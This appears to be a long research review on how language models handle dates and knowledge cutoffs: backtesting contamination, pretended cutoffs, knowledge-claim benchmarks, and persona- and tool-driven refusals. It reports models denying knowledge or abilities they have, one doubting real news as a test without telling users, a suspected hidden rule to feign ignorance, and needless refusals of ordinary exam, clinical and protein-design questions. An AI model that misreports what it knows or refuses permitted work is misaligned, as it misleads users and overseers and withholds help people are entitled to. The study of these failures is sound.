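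Search results don't always lead a model to accept the date it is given. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, a post from early 2026, quotes reasoning in which Gemini 3 Pro described real news reports as "almost certainly simulated" and treated the correct date in its prompt, February 12, 2026, as further evidence of a test. The model then planned to answer as if the reports were true, and according to the post, its answers were nearly always reasonable. Users who saw only those answers would have had no reason to suspect that it doubted the date.

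Pretraining may explain some of this doubt. In a model's training data, text about the period after its cutoff can only be a forecast, a plan or fiction. A model that infers what kind of document it is processing may therefore classify a news story from 2026 as invented. Post-training has to teach it that the current date may really be after its cutoff.

A model that is wrong about the current date can also answer as if it lacked knowledge it should have. Van Adrichem and colleagues cite a case from September 2025, when the programmer Simon Willison asked Google's Nano Banana model about events in December 2024. The model replied that the date was in the future, although its documented knowledge cutoff was June 2025. If that cutoff is accurate, its training data covered December 2024.

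Doubt about a date can even stop a model from answering questions unrelated to time. Zahran and colleagues searched for dates that would change models' output and found some that made two Llama models refuse ordinary exam questions. One refusal cited a knowledge cutoff of December 2023 and a current year of 3846. But the implausible year can't be the whole explanation. A particular date in 3846 lowered Llama-3.1-8B's exam accuracy by 36.5 points, but when the researchers fixed the day at July 14, none of the years they tried between 1 and 9999 lowered it by more than 5.2 points.

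Google's *Prompt design strategies*, a guide for developers, recommends telling Gemini 3 Flash "Remember it is 2026 this year" in the system prompt, along with its knowledge cutoff of January 2025. Giving both dates could help the model infer why recent events are missing from its training data. The advice about the year is mainly meant for search queries, where the results can supply newer facts. Phan and Nguyen's results suggest that developers should also put the date in the question when a model answers from memory.

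## Pretending to an earlier knowledge cutoff

The surest way to test a forecaster is to ask about future events and wait for the outcomes. This can take months or years, so researchers usually run a backtest instead, as *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel et al., 2025) notes. They choose a past date, ask the model what will happen next and score its answers immediately. Researchers can exclude later data when they train a conventional statistical model, but a language model may have read about the outcomes in training. If it simply remembers them, the backtest doesn't measure its ability to forecast.

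*ChatMacro* (Alam, Boyle and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading a backtest can be. ChatGPT's forecasts of US inflation were about as accurate as existing benchmarks when prompts placed it in the past, but the forecasts collected in real time were largely inaccurate and stale.

If telling a model to ignore everything after 2018 kept it from using later facts, researchers could test it on decades of history with little effort. The instruction covers everything after a date, so it is much broader than the limits on what a character such as Shakespeare would know.

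### Answers that switch

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, tested such instructions on three sets of questions:

- The 675 factual items ask about things that have changed, such as who the US president is. With a cutoff in 2022, the right answer is Joe Biden.
- The 303 word-meaning items ask for definitions. With a cutoff around 2010, "TikTok" should mean the sound of a clock.
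- The 689 counterfactual items ask for a prediction that a later event upset.

In one counterfactual item, the model has to say when Tokyo will hold the Olympics, with a cutoff of 2018. The correct answer is 2020, the scheduled year, because the COVID-19 pandemic had not yet delayed the Games to 2021. The model has to disregard the pandemic even though the question doesn't mention it.

In both versions of the instruction, Gao and colleagues told the model that its memory ended on a certain date and that it must assume it had never learned anything later. Averaged over the two versions and three models (DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.1-405B and GPT-4o), the success rate was about 82.5% on factual items, 70.0% on word meanings and 19.2% on counterfactuals.

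"Success" here means that the answer changed. The factual and counterfactual items had two options, one correct with the model's real cutoff and one with the pretended cutoff, and a switch between them counted as success. For word meanings, let *o* be a numerical representation of the model's definition, and let *m* stand for the same kind of representation of the old or new meaning. The score is

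$$r(o) = \frac{\cos(o, m_{\text{old}})}{\cos(o, m_{\text{old}}) + \cos(o, m_{\text{new}})}$$

where the cosine measures similarity. The model succeeded if *r* was higher with the instruction than without it. A definition that was still mostly modern could therefore count as forgetting if it had moved slightly toward the old meaning.

Counting switches can also understate success. If a model answers 2020 even without being given a cutoff, it can't switch to 2020, so the item counts as a failure. Gao and colleagues kept an item if any of three checking models gave the expected modern answer, so the models they tested may have got some items wrong even before being given a cutoff.

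A model can change its answer without forgetting anything. It might answer 2020 because it can't retrieve the delay, or because it recalls the delay and works out that nobody in 2018 could have foreseen it. In the second case, the model uses the fact it is supposed to have forgotten.

The results for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, suggest that the second process is common. On counterfactual items, DeepSeek-R1 succeeded 70% to 72% of the time and OpenAI's o3 48% to 53%, compared with 13% to 20% for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o. A model that had lost its knowledge of the pandemic could get 2020 from the usual four-year cycle with little extra reasoning. Reasoning helps more if the model has to identify which later events affected the answer and undo their effects. This is an inference, because Gao and colleagues scored only the answers, not the reasoning.

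### Restating the cutoff before answering

Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, added two short steps to one of Gao and colleagues' instructions. In self-recall, the model first writes a sentence restating its cutoff. In question-recall, it writes a short overview of relevant facts available by then, with their years.

Asai and colleagues also used a stricter measure for counterfactual items, under which the model succeeds only if it picks the right answer for the pretended cutoff. The table gives the results on this measure.

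| Model | Instruction alone | With "Let's think step by step" | With self-recall, then question-recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 39.0% | 32.6% | 58.6% |
| GPT-4o | 50.5% | 25.1% | 66.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.6% | 61.2% | 70.2% |

With both recall steps, these scores would be another 6 to 12 points higher if any changed answer counted as success. The models had answered all these questions correctly without a cutoff, so the extra changed answers were either wrong for both dates or not valid answers. The recall steps helped less elsewhere, raising scores on word meanings by at most about 4 points and slightly lowering gpt-oss-120b's score on factual items.

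Given the same instruction, GPT-4o changed its answer on 14.4% of Gao and colleagues' counterfactual items and 56.7% of Asai and colleagues'. Asai and colleagues kept only questions that every model answered correctly without a cutoff, which may explain part of the difference. If so, the 19.2% average makes pretended cutoffs look less effective at changing answers than they are.

Asking GPT-4o to think step by step halved its score, although models trained to reason had done better than others in the earlier study. Asai and colleagues suspect that writing out steps brings up facts from after the pretended cutoff, which then influence the answer. Reasoning may help only when the model uses it to filter out those facts.

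Asai and colleagues also built a test from 900 historical events whose dates Llama-3.3-70B could state correctly. They gave the model a cutoff between zero and nine years before each event and asked whether the event had ever occurred. It answered "no" 72.0% of the time with the plain instruction and 89.5% with both recall steps. Because "no" was always correct, a prompt that made the model deny every event would have scored 100%. Including events from before the cutoff would show whether the model was denying only the later ones.

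### Forecasts that use later knowledge

Forecasting real events is a harder test of forgetting, because even a slight influence from a remembered outcome can improve a forecast, even if the model never mentions that outcome. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models, including GPT-5.1, questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and told them to use only knowledge from before January 1, 2023. About 200 of the questions had been settled before every model's stated cutoff, so the models had probably seen the outcomes. Another 276 were settled after every model's stated cutoff.

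Each model gave a probability *p*, and its Brier score on a question was (*p* − *y*)², where *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A lower score is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. If the instruction had fully worked, the models would have done equally well on both groups of questions, but it closed only 48% of the gap in their scores. Human forecasters did about equally well on both groups, with scores of 0.232 and 0.243, so the later questions were probably not much harder.

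Some of the leaks were obvious. When asked whether a new country would join NATO in 2023, Gemini-2.5-Flash cited votes by the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments and gave a probability of 100%. But an automated check found no explicit reference to later information in at least 98% of the models' written reasoning, and the gap remained. So the absence of later information from a model's written reasoning is only weak evidence that its forecast didn't use any.

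The gap was larger in the three reasoning models than in the other six (0.086 against 0.064 with direct answers), the reverse of Gao and colleagues' result. This may be because a model can work out how an uninformed person would have answered the Olympics question, whereas a forecast requires it to reproduce how uncertain that person would have been, and better reasoning may not help with that. The reasoning models may also have stored more of the outcomes.

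Eliseev and Seleznev (2026), in *Fake Date Tests*, looked for leaks without scoring forecasts. They wrote two prompts containing the same few economic figures and told the model to ignore everything else after May 15, 2002. They gave the current date as May 2005 in one prompt and February 2030 in the other, and asked for US interest rates a year after that date. A model that obeyed the cutoff would have no other information about either period, so its forecasts should have the same distribution under both prompts.

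Eliseev and Seleznev compared 100 forecasts from each prompt for 80 real dates. Kimi-K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1 all failed. A model might react to a date for reasons unrelated to memory, so they also varied the date while setting the cutoff near the models' release, which left almost nothing to forget. The forecasts then changed much less, so such reactions probably explain only a small part of the failure. But a model might also have misread the task by taking the stated date as the cutoff.

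A past date can make a model use more of what it knows about that period. In *HindsightBench*, Jia (2026) gave 15 models monthly snapshots of the US economy, asked which way markets would move, and measured how much more often the models predicted a fall in 11 crisis months than in 36 calm ones. Adding the date to snapshots that otherwise concealed it significantly widened this difference in all six models from 2026, but in none of the three from 2024 where Jia could measure it.

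Jia also put false dates on the snapshots, and the model's pessimism followed the false dates. In Claude Haiku 4.5, the difference between crisis and calm months was 49.5 percentage points larger when Jia sorted the months by their false dates than by their true ones, so the date changed which knowledge the model used. Some of that knowledge may have been legitimate, since people in late 2008 already knew they were in a crisis. Even so, a researcher who adds a date to keep the model from using later knowledge may instead prompt it to recall what happened around that date.

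### Financial facts that models say they don't know

Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, directly compared what models know with what they claim to know. Their benchmark, FinDendro, contains 2,226 dated US facts from 1999 to 2026: 1,353 economic statistics such as inflation, 540 month-end share prices and 333 Federal Reserve interest rate decisions. They score answers against the first published figure, which matters because Crane, Karra and Soto (2025), in *Total Recall?*, found that models mix first releases with later revisions.

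Each fact appears in four separate prompts. For US inflation in June 2023, the candidate values are 3.0%, 3.4%, 3.2% and 2.8%, and the prompts are:

1. A value question asks what inflation was, and the model picks one of the four values.
2. A recall question offers each value twice, once with "I know this value" and once as a best guess by a model that doesn't know it.
3. A prediction question asks the model to predict the value. Again, each value appears twice, once as an outcome the model already knows and once as a real prediction.
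4. A dated prediction question has the same options but first tells the model to assume that today is May 31, 2023, and to answer as it would on that date.

Two controls make it harder to score well without remembering the outcome. Many statistics barely change from month to month, so repeating last month's value would often work. Qian and colleagues excluded the 47% of numerical facts for which it would, leaving 1,007. The Federal Reserve left rates unchanged in 78% of months, so they averaged accuracy separately over increases, decreases and no change, which gives a model that always answers "unchanged" a score of one third. Chance accuracy on the remaining 1,340 facts is then

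$$\frac{1007 \times \frac{1}{4} + 333 \times \frac{1}{3}}{1340} \approx 0.27$$

The table's first column gives accuracy on the value question, and the second shows how often responses to the recall question included a claim of knowledge. The last two columns give results for the prediction question, first without a past date and then with one.

| Model | Correct | Claimed to know | Correct when it disclaimed knowledge | Claims, without → with date | Accuracy, without → with date |
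|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 38% | 61% | 39% → 1% | 76% → 75% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 28% | 48% | 37% → 46% | 44% → 43% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 20% | 34% | 33% → 4% | 43% → 44% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 43% | 48% | 29% | 63% → 0% | 41% → 41% |

GPT-5 answered 76% of the facts correctly but claimed to know only 38%. The 76% covers only the 1,340 facts that remained after the controls, while the 38% also covers the facts they removed. More detailed results imply that GPT-5 claimed to know about 45% of the 1,340, so the gap is smaller but still large.

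GPT-5 was right on 61% of the facts it said it didn't know. It was right on 75% of those from before its knowledge ended and 33% of those from after. A backtest limited to facts that GPT-5 said it didn't know would therefore still be badly contaminated.

For example, GPT-5 said that it didn't know Intel's share price at the end of January 2021, then correctly guessed $55.51 from four options. When told that it was December 31, 2020, it again said it didn't know the price and "predicted" $55.51. GPT-5 claimed to know only 5% of share prices but chose correctly for 59%, compared with the 25% expected by chance.

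These denials may be honest. A model with a vague memory that Intel traded around $55 could choose $55.51 from a list and still reasonably say that it doesn't know the exact price, because recognizing a value is easier than recalling it. But even a vague memory is enough to inflate a backtest's score.

When given the past date, GPT-5, GPT-4o and Llama almost entirely stopped claiming prior knowledge, but their accuracy barely changed. DeepSeek's accuracy also stayed about the same, but the rate at which it claimed knowledge rose from 37% to 46%. Two smaller Qwen models claimed knowledge less often, but still did so 45% and 53% of the time.

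### How both results can be true

Gao and colleagues report that instructing a model to pretend it has an earlier cutoff works on most factual questions, while Qian and colleagues find that a past date has almost no effect on accuracy. These findings seem to conflict largely because the two studies define success differently.

In Gao and colleagues' factual items, one of the options is the right answer for the earlier date. A model that has stored both the earlier and the later president can choose the earlier one while still having access to the later one. In FinDendro, all four options are possible future values, so none is correct as of the past date. The model still has to choose one, and any memory of the outcome can influence its choice.

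An access gate would make FinDendro accuracy fall toward chance when the prompt gives a past date. For GPT-5, a more realistic floor is 39%, its score on dated predictions about months after its knowledge ended, because it can sometimes guess from trends. It scored 83% on months before that point. The results are strong evidence against an access gate for these facts and this instruction. GPT-5's claims nearly disappeared, as we would expect from an expression gate.

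The factual items can't distinguish the two gates, since either could produce the earlier president's name. The counterfactual failures are evidence against a complete access gate, because a model that couldn't retrieve anything about the pandemic should have little trouble answering 2020. An access gate that blocks only some facts is still possible.

FinDendro also used a mild instruction, "Answer as you would on that date," which doesn't forbid using later knowledge. A model could take it as a request for the best possible prediction. Gao and colleagues' instructions were much stricter, and FinDendro's choices might have given a different result under them. Li and colleagues' findings suggest that a stricter instruction would reduce the use of later knowledge without eliminating it.

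None of these experiments used the newest models. GPT-5, the strongest model in FinDendro, is a generation older than GPT-6. Phan and Nguyen tested newer models on Vietnam's merged provinces. When the question began "As of January 2025", a date before the reform, nine of 11 models gave only the old province 88% to 100% of the time. GPT-6-Luna and Tencent's HY4 did so only 45% to 46% of the time, so even newer models don't always answer for the stated date. The other nine may still have had access to the new map, because the old province, like the earlier president, was a stored answer they could give.

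### Claimed and measured cutoffs

If instructions can't make a model forget, researchers can test it only on events after its knowledge ends, and the available answers about when that happens often conflict. Qian and colleagues set a threshold halfway between chance and a model's accuracy for 2015 to 2020, so a model that scored 77% for those years would have a threshold of 52%. They defined the end of the model's knowledge as the last quarter in which its accuracy, averaged over two quarters, stayed above that threshold.

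In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) asked models 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025 and looked for sudden drops in answer quality. The table compares both kinds of estimate with the cutoff date each model gave when asked and the one its developer published.

| Model | Financial facts | News | Model's answer | Developer's date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Q3 2024 | not in the study | October 2024 | September 2024 |
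| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Q3 2024 | not in the study | July 2024 | none |
| GPT-4o | Q1 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Q2 2021 | October 2023 | December 2023 | December 2023 |
| Grok-4 | not in the study | late 2024 | November 2023 | November 2024 |
| gpt-oss-120b | not in the study | September 2023 | September 2021 | July 2024 |

A model's own answer about its knowledge cutoff can be off by a year or more. Grok-4 gave a date one year earlier than the cutoff its developer states, and gpt-oss-120b gave a date almost three years earlier. A researcher who trusted either answer would assume that the model doesn't know about many events it actually remembers, and would treat those events as safe to test it on.

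Llama's results show that a model may have different cutoffs for different kinds of facts. Its knowledge of financial figures faded in mid-2021, but it could answer questions about news up to late 2023. It also claimed to know financial facts up to early 2023, seven quarters after its accuracy had collapsed. Qian and colleagues recommend using measured boundaries like these to choose backtest periods. But a model that can't recall exchange rates from 2022 may still remember the war in Ukraine, which would help it predict those rates. A boundary measured on one kind of fact therefore doesn't guarantee that later periods are free of leaks.

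Knowledge can also fade gradually. Claude Sonnet 4's answers got worse for news from February 2023 onward, and worse again from December 2024. It declined to answer 28.7% of questions about news before the first drop, 46.8% between the two and 95.1% after the second. Pęzik and colleagues' prompt told models to write "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer. Since GPT-5 was right about many facts it denied knowing, a test that allows refusals may place the end of a model's knowledge too early.

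Telling a model that its cutoff is later than the one it gives may also change its answers. GPT-4o gave its cutoff as October 2023. When Paleka and colleagues asked it when President Biden met China's leader, Xi Jinping, in 2023, it replied that there was no public record of a meeting. When the system prompt gave its cutoff as November 2023, it correctly answered November 15. The later cutoff may have led the model to report a fact that it had stored but wouldn't otherwise report. However, news reports in October had already discussed a possible visit, and Paleka and colleagues caution that GPT-4o may have guessed the date.

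Uncertain cutoffs also complicate comparisons between models. Li and colleagues compared GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 on questions from late 2024, after GPT-5.1's stated cutoff but before the cutoff they used for DeepSeek. DeepSeek's better score, 0.136 against 0.204, was part of their evidence for leakage. Qian and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek's financial knowledge ends before the date of those questions. If its knowledge of other subjects ends then too, the evidence for leakage would be weaker.

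Some researchers avoid the problem by collecting forecasts before anyone knows the outcome, as *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) does for economic statistics. Others train models only on text from before a chosen date. Qian and colleagues tested 11 such models with cutoffs between 2014 and 2022. The models' accuracy was 25% to 30% on facts from both before and after their cutoffs. These models can't leak later outcomes, but they also showed almost no knowledge of earlier facts, so they are too weak to show how a capable model would forecast without hindsight.

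## Refusals that depend on the assigned role

In the tests on financial facts, GPT-5 said it didn't know figures that it could often pick from a list. Models also leave questions unanswered by claiming to lack an ability or by declining to help. For example, a model asked which instrument measures wind speed could fail to answer "an anemometer" in any of these three ways.

| Kind of non-answer | Example | Likely problem | Remedy |
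|---|---|---|---|
| "I do not know" | "I don't know what that instrument is called." | A missing fact | More training, or a source with the fact |
| "I cannot, because of what I am" | "I'm a weather service, so I can only report the weather." | A mistaken self-description | A correct description of what the model can do |
| "I will not" | "I won't help, because wind readings could help someone aim a weapon." | An overcautious policy | A better policy |

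A grader that checks only for the word "anemometer" marks all three replies wrong, so the same score could come from a model that never learned the word, one that misunderstands its job, or one that applies a bad rule.

A refusal's wording doesn't always show whether the model lacks the ability or knowledge to do what was asked. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) quotes Llama-3-8B as replying, "I cannot create a website that features debatable content." The model can write such a website, so "cannot" here means "will not". "I don't know" can be just as inaccurate, as when models playing characters denied knowing modern facts.

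von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues (2024), in *Cannot or Should Not?*, sorted refusals into 16 categories, some for things a model cannot do and others for things it should not do. Their "cannot" group includes both missing information, such as events after the knowledge cutoff, and missing abilities, such as drawing a picture. A test of knowledge has to separate these, because a model that wrongly denies an ability may still have stored the answer.

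Models rarely claim inability when a request really is harmful. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 200 harmful requests to 16 models, which refused 77% of the time. Of these refusals, 70% gave an ethical reason, 6% cited the model's own rules, 1% claimed inability and 23% gave no reason.

### What refusals do to a test score

Let *r* be the share of questions a model refuses and *A* its accuracy on the rest. If refusals count as errors, its score is

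$$S = (1 - r)\,A$$

Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, measured both how often the model refused and how accurate it was when it answered. On 1,273 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, Claude Fable 5 scored 79.7%, while two older Claude models and GPT-5 scored 94.3% to 96.0%. But Fable 5 refused 17.4% of the questions and answered 96.6% of the rest correctly. If it had answered every refused question correctly, it would have scored about 97%.

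Excluding refusals can inflate the score of a model that refuses the hardest questions. That probably isn't the main explanation here, because the other three models all correctly answered 215 of the 258 questions that Fable 5 refused or got wrong. Basic science made up 92.3% of the refused questions, compared with 45.1% of the answered ones.

On a harder set of specialist exam questions, 266 of Fable 5's 305 refusals contained no text, only a code marking a refusal. The other 39 came with substantial clinical reasoning, so the model was using medical knowledge when something blocked its answer. A filter around the model may have caused these refusals. If so, the empty ones fit none of the three kinds of non-answer, because the model made no claim about what it knew, could do or would do.

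### A role that increases refusals

A role can also change how often a model refuses requests. In the study that found lower exam scores with expert personas, Hu and colleagues tested a "safety monitor" persona on JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests written to get past a model's safeguards. A persona description of about 150 tokens raised the refusal rate from 53.2% to 70.9%. The short version, "You are a safety monitor", raised it by 8.9 percentage points.

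The test used only 79 requests, so these gains amount to 14 and 7 more refusals. The long description also includes an instruction to maintain "firm boundaries against genuinely harmful content", so it partly tells the model to refuse. The short version better isolates the effect of the role, but that effect is less certain.

The headline figures seem to come from Qwen2.5-7B with an empty system prompt. The table gives fuller results, with each model's default prompt as the baseline. HarmBench is another set of harmful requests, and Hu and colleagues used 400 of them.

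| Model | JailbreakBench: default | Average of 12 personas | Safety monitor | HarmBench: default | Average of 12 personas | Safety monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.7% | 53.2% | 69.6% | 62.0% | 62.3% | 66.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.0% | 17.7% | 29.1% | 66.5% | 68.8% | 79.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 68.4% | 65.2% | 68.4% | 94.5% | 95.0% | 96.0% |
| R1-Llama-8B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
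| R1-Qwen-7B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

When assigned the role of safety monitor, Qwen and Llama refused well above their average rate across all personas, which was itself close to the default rate. The meaning of the role therefore matters for refusals, whereas on the MMLU exam a matched expert did no better overall than other personas. Interference can't easily explain an increase that depends on this particular role.

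The two R1 models refused almost nothing under any persona. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the models' extra training on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. That training included no examples of safe behavior, and they argue that it erased the refusals the original models had learned. They conclude that a persona can only amplify behavior that remains after training.

The zeros are weaker evidence for this than they seem. Hu and colleagues cut off every reply at 256 tokens, and a reasoning model may still be reasoning by then. They also generally had each model judge its own replies, so an R1 model that judged poorly could have missed its own refusals. Even if the zeros are accurate, a persona's failure to restore a behavior doesn't prove that training erased it. A stronger test would directly instruct the R1 models to refuse harmful requests and have a separate model judge their complete replies.

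Hu and colleagues also didn't report whether the safety monitor refused more harmless requests. In *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff*, 21 models refused between 0.26% and 40.70% of harmless requests, and this rate had almost no correlation with how often they complied with harmful ones (*r* = −0.03). A higher refusal rate on JailbreakBench therefore doesn't establish that the role made a model better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

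### Needless refusals

In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested whether personas cause needless refusals. They gave 16 small and medium open-weight models 15 personas defined by gender, race, religion or disability and varied the wording of the task in nine ways. Models refused 1.4% of the time when asked whether one sentence followed from another, 5.6% when rating politeness and 14.7% when rating offensiveness.

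The researchers also ran the offensiveness task without a persona. Adding one raised Qwen1.5-32B's refusal rate from zero to 17.3% and Gemma-2-9B's from almost zero to 13.2%. Llama-2-13B refused 87.4% of the time with a persona, but it also refused about 75% of the time without one, so the persona didn't cause most of its refusals.

Refusal rates also varied by persona, averaging 14.7% for a Black person, 12.3% for a white person and 4.2% for an able-bodied person. These prompts are similar in length, so adding words to the prompt can't explain the whole effect. The models may have learned to treat race as a sensitive topic, since refusals were high for both Black and white personas.

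Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues conclude that personas matter less as models become more capable, and that the choice of model and task matters more. The Llama and Qwen families mostly fit this pattern, with refusals close to zero in their latest versions, but Gemma got worse between its first and second generations. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier.

The researchers counted a reply as a refusal if it began with a phrase such as "I cannot" or "as an AI". Their count therefore combines "I can't assist with this request" with replies such as "I am an AI and don't have personal opinions or beliefs". In the second reply, the model rejects the assigned role because it conflicts with the model's description of itself as an AI. Without separate counts, we can't tell how much of the persona effect comes from this conflict and how much comes from caution about sensitive topics.

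*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 19 models refused or deflected 141 requests for help with protein design. The requests came in sets of three, with the same kind of task applied to a harmless human protein, a protein from a dangerous pathogen, and one from a tightly controlled organism or toxin. All the models were told that they were a "helpful computational biology research assistant", but their rates ranged from less than 1% to about 95%. Kimi K2.6 had the highest rate, and since a third of the requests were harmless, it must have refused or deflected at least 84% of those.

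Weidener and colleagues then tried four other system prompts on 36 of the requests. Refusal rates varied with the prompt by at most 6.7 percentage points in the two Anthropic models, but by 27 to 87 points in the three models from other companies. Almost all of the Anthropic models' refusals came with the same reason, a safety policy. Weidener and colleagues suspect that Anthropic's service around the models produced these refusals, which would explain why rewording the prompt made so little difference.

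### Denying an ability the model has

The clearest measurements of how often models say "I cannot" come from tests that give them a tool they don't need. For *When Tools Get in the Way*, Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) wrote 500 simple questions in ten subjects. For each subject, they gave the model a tool that was related to the question but couldn't answer it. For example, a model with a tool for looking up the current weather might be asked which instrument measures wind speed.

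Six models answered 98.2% of the questions correctly without the tool, so they had stored almost all of the facts. Accuracy fell to 63.5% when the tool was available. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite correctly named the anemometer without the weather tool, but with the tool it replied that it could only provide weather information. No instruction in the prompt limited the models to the tool's subject.

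| Model | No tool | Unneeded tool | How often it used the tool | Unneeded tool, with corrected description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 99.4% | 23.4% | 7.8% | 64.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6% | 59.4% | 19.4% | 93.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 65.6% | 26.0% | 93.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 94.8% | 38.0% | 76.0% | 83.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 95.8% | 94.6% | 2.4% | 95.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 99.6% | 100.0% | 16.0% | 97.6% |

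Calling the wrong tool does not fully explain the loss. Flash-Lite failed on 76.6% of the questions but used the tool on only 7.8%, so it failed on at least 68.8% without any tool call. Llama used the tool far more often, which may have caused many of its errors. Paturi and colleagues scored only whether each answer was correct, so we don't know how many failures were false denials of ability. GPT-OSS and Grok lost almost nothing, so the effect depends heavily on the model. None of the six models tested is a current flagship.

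Correcting the self-description restored most of the lost answers. When the researchers added a note to the system prompt saying that tools are optional and don't limit the model's general knowledge, average accuracy across the six models rose from 63.5% to 88.0% (last column). However, the note also included an instruction to answer "from your own knowledge rather than refusing", so the improvement could come from this instruction as well as from the corrected description. Testing the note without that instruction would separate the two effects. With the note, GPT-OSS also used the tool less often on questions that required it (72.4% of the time instead of 94.4%).

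Paturi and colleagues interpret the recovery as evidence that the models misunderstood what the tool implied, and that the tool did not interfere with retrieval. A misunderstanding is plausible, because models did worst on questions close to the tool's function, such as finding an indefinite integral with a tool for definite integrals. We would expect this if they treated the tool's limits as their own. But the recovery is also consistent with an access gate.

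A model may also claim ignorance when it is following a policy not to answer. *State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models* (2025) is a case study of an assistant that repeatedly said it lacked information when a user asked it to criticize its provider, but readily criticized other companies. The user suspected a hidden rule against negative judgments of the provider. The replies are consistent with such a rule, but one case study can't confirm it or show how common this behavior is.

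### Who the user claims to be

The user's stated identity can change an answer even when the model's own role stays the same. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) compares 41 models' replies to descriptions of the same mental health cases, written from the perspective of a clinician, a caregiver or a patient. The models recommended consulting a professional in 95% of replies to caregivers and patients, and in 66% of replies to clinicians. The gap was largest for questions about therapy and medication. A gap is reasonable, since a clinician is already a professional. A reply can recommend a professional and still answer the question in full, so the difference doesn't show that patients received less information.

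Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues found in *Who's asking?* (2024) that a model's view of its user affected what it refused, and that content a model refuses to give can still be present inside the network.

Some prompts change the model's role and the user's identity together. Okonkwo and colleagues tested Fable 5 on 1,122 descriptions of patients with rare diseases. The prompt began "You are a clinical decision support system assisting a specialist physician", which describes both the model and the user. Fable 5 refused 1,115 of the cases, while the three other models refused none. When the researchers repeated the refused cases with a plainer prompt that mentioned neither the role nor the physician, Fable 5 refused 1,011 of them again (90.7%).

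In the other 104 cases, the model ranked the correct disease first 39.4% of the time, compared with 21% to 28% for the other models across all cases. These 104 cases may have been easier than average, but the model clearly had relevant knowledge that it had not used when it refused. It might have answered some of them if the researchers had just run the original prompt again.

The new prompt's effect depended mostly on the disease. With it, the model answered about half of the 82 cases from one source, nearly all of them autoimmune and rheumatic diseases in adults, but only about two of 624 from a collection dominated by severe inherited metabolic disorders. Okonkwo and colleagues attribute these refusal rates to the original prompt, but across all sources the rates imply 1,011 refusals, which is the total for the new, plainer prompt.

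## What changes inside the network

A refusal or a denial is the last step of a long computation, and the two gates differ in what happens before it. The usual argument for an expression gate combines evidence from a model's answers with evidence from its activations. It has three premises:

1. Without the cue, the model answers correctly.
2. With the cue, it answers differently.
3. With the cue in place, the network still represents the fact and can still use it.

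If all three are true, the cue changed what the model said and left its access to the fact intact.

Researchers can check the two premises about answers by asking forced-choice questions with and without the cue, as long as they also test an equally long prompt without a role. The premise about the network is harder to check. They would have to show both that the network represents a fact and that this representation affects its answers, because the first can be true without the second.

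### Measuring what a network represents as true

A language model holds a long list of numbers, called activations, at each token, and every layer adds to them. Attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, while components called MLPs transform the activations at a single token. After the last layer, the activations at the final token determine a score, or logit, for every possible next token.

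Truth probes use the activations partway through. Sturgeon and colleagues trained theirs on 800 true and 800 false statements. For a statement *x*, let **h**(*x*) be the activations at its last token in one layer. Logistic regression finds weights **w** and a constant *b* that make the score

$$s(x) = \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{h}(x) + b$$

high for true statements and low for false ones. A change of prompt can move all the scores up or down together, so they also used a calibrated scale:

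$$z(x) = \frac{s(x) - \bar{s}_{\text{false}}}{\bar{s}_{\text{true}} - \bar{s}_{\text{false}}}$$

The barred terms are the average scores of known false statements and known true statements. A score equal to the average for false statements gives a *z* of 0, and one equal to the average for true statements gives a *z* of 1.

The researchers studied 15 historical personas: ten real people, such as Darwin and Marie Curie, and five types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each persona, they generated 120 falsehoods the persona would have believed and 120 on similar topics it would have rejected. Darwin's believed falsehoods include "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves." All these claims are false, so they should all score low if the network keeps its modern view. If the role changes what the network represents as true, the scores of the believed claims should move toward 1 while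 those of the rejected claims stay low.

With a detailed system prompt, Llama 3.3 70B answered every question about its name, birthplace, era and occupation in character. Such prompts change the internal representation of truth only slightly, and the clearest evidence is from a smaller model, Qwen3-8B. In that model, a system prompt moved the claims a persona believes ahead of those it rejects by 0.033 on the calibrated scale, about 3% of the distance from false to true, and only nine of the 15 personas showed any lead.

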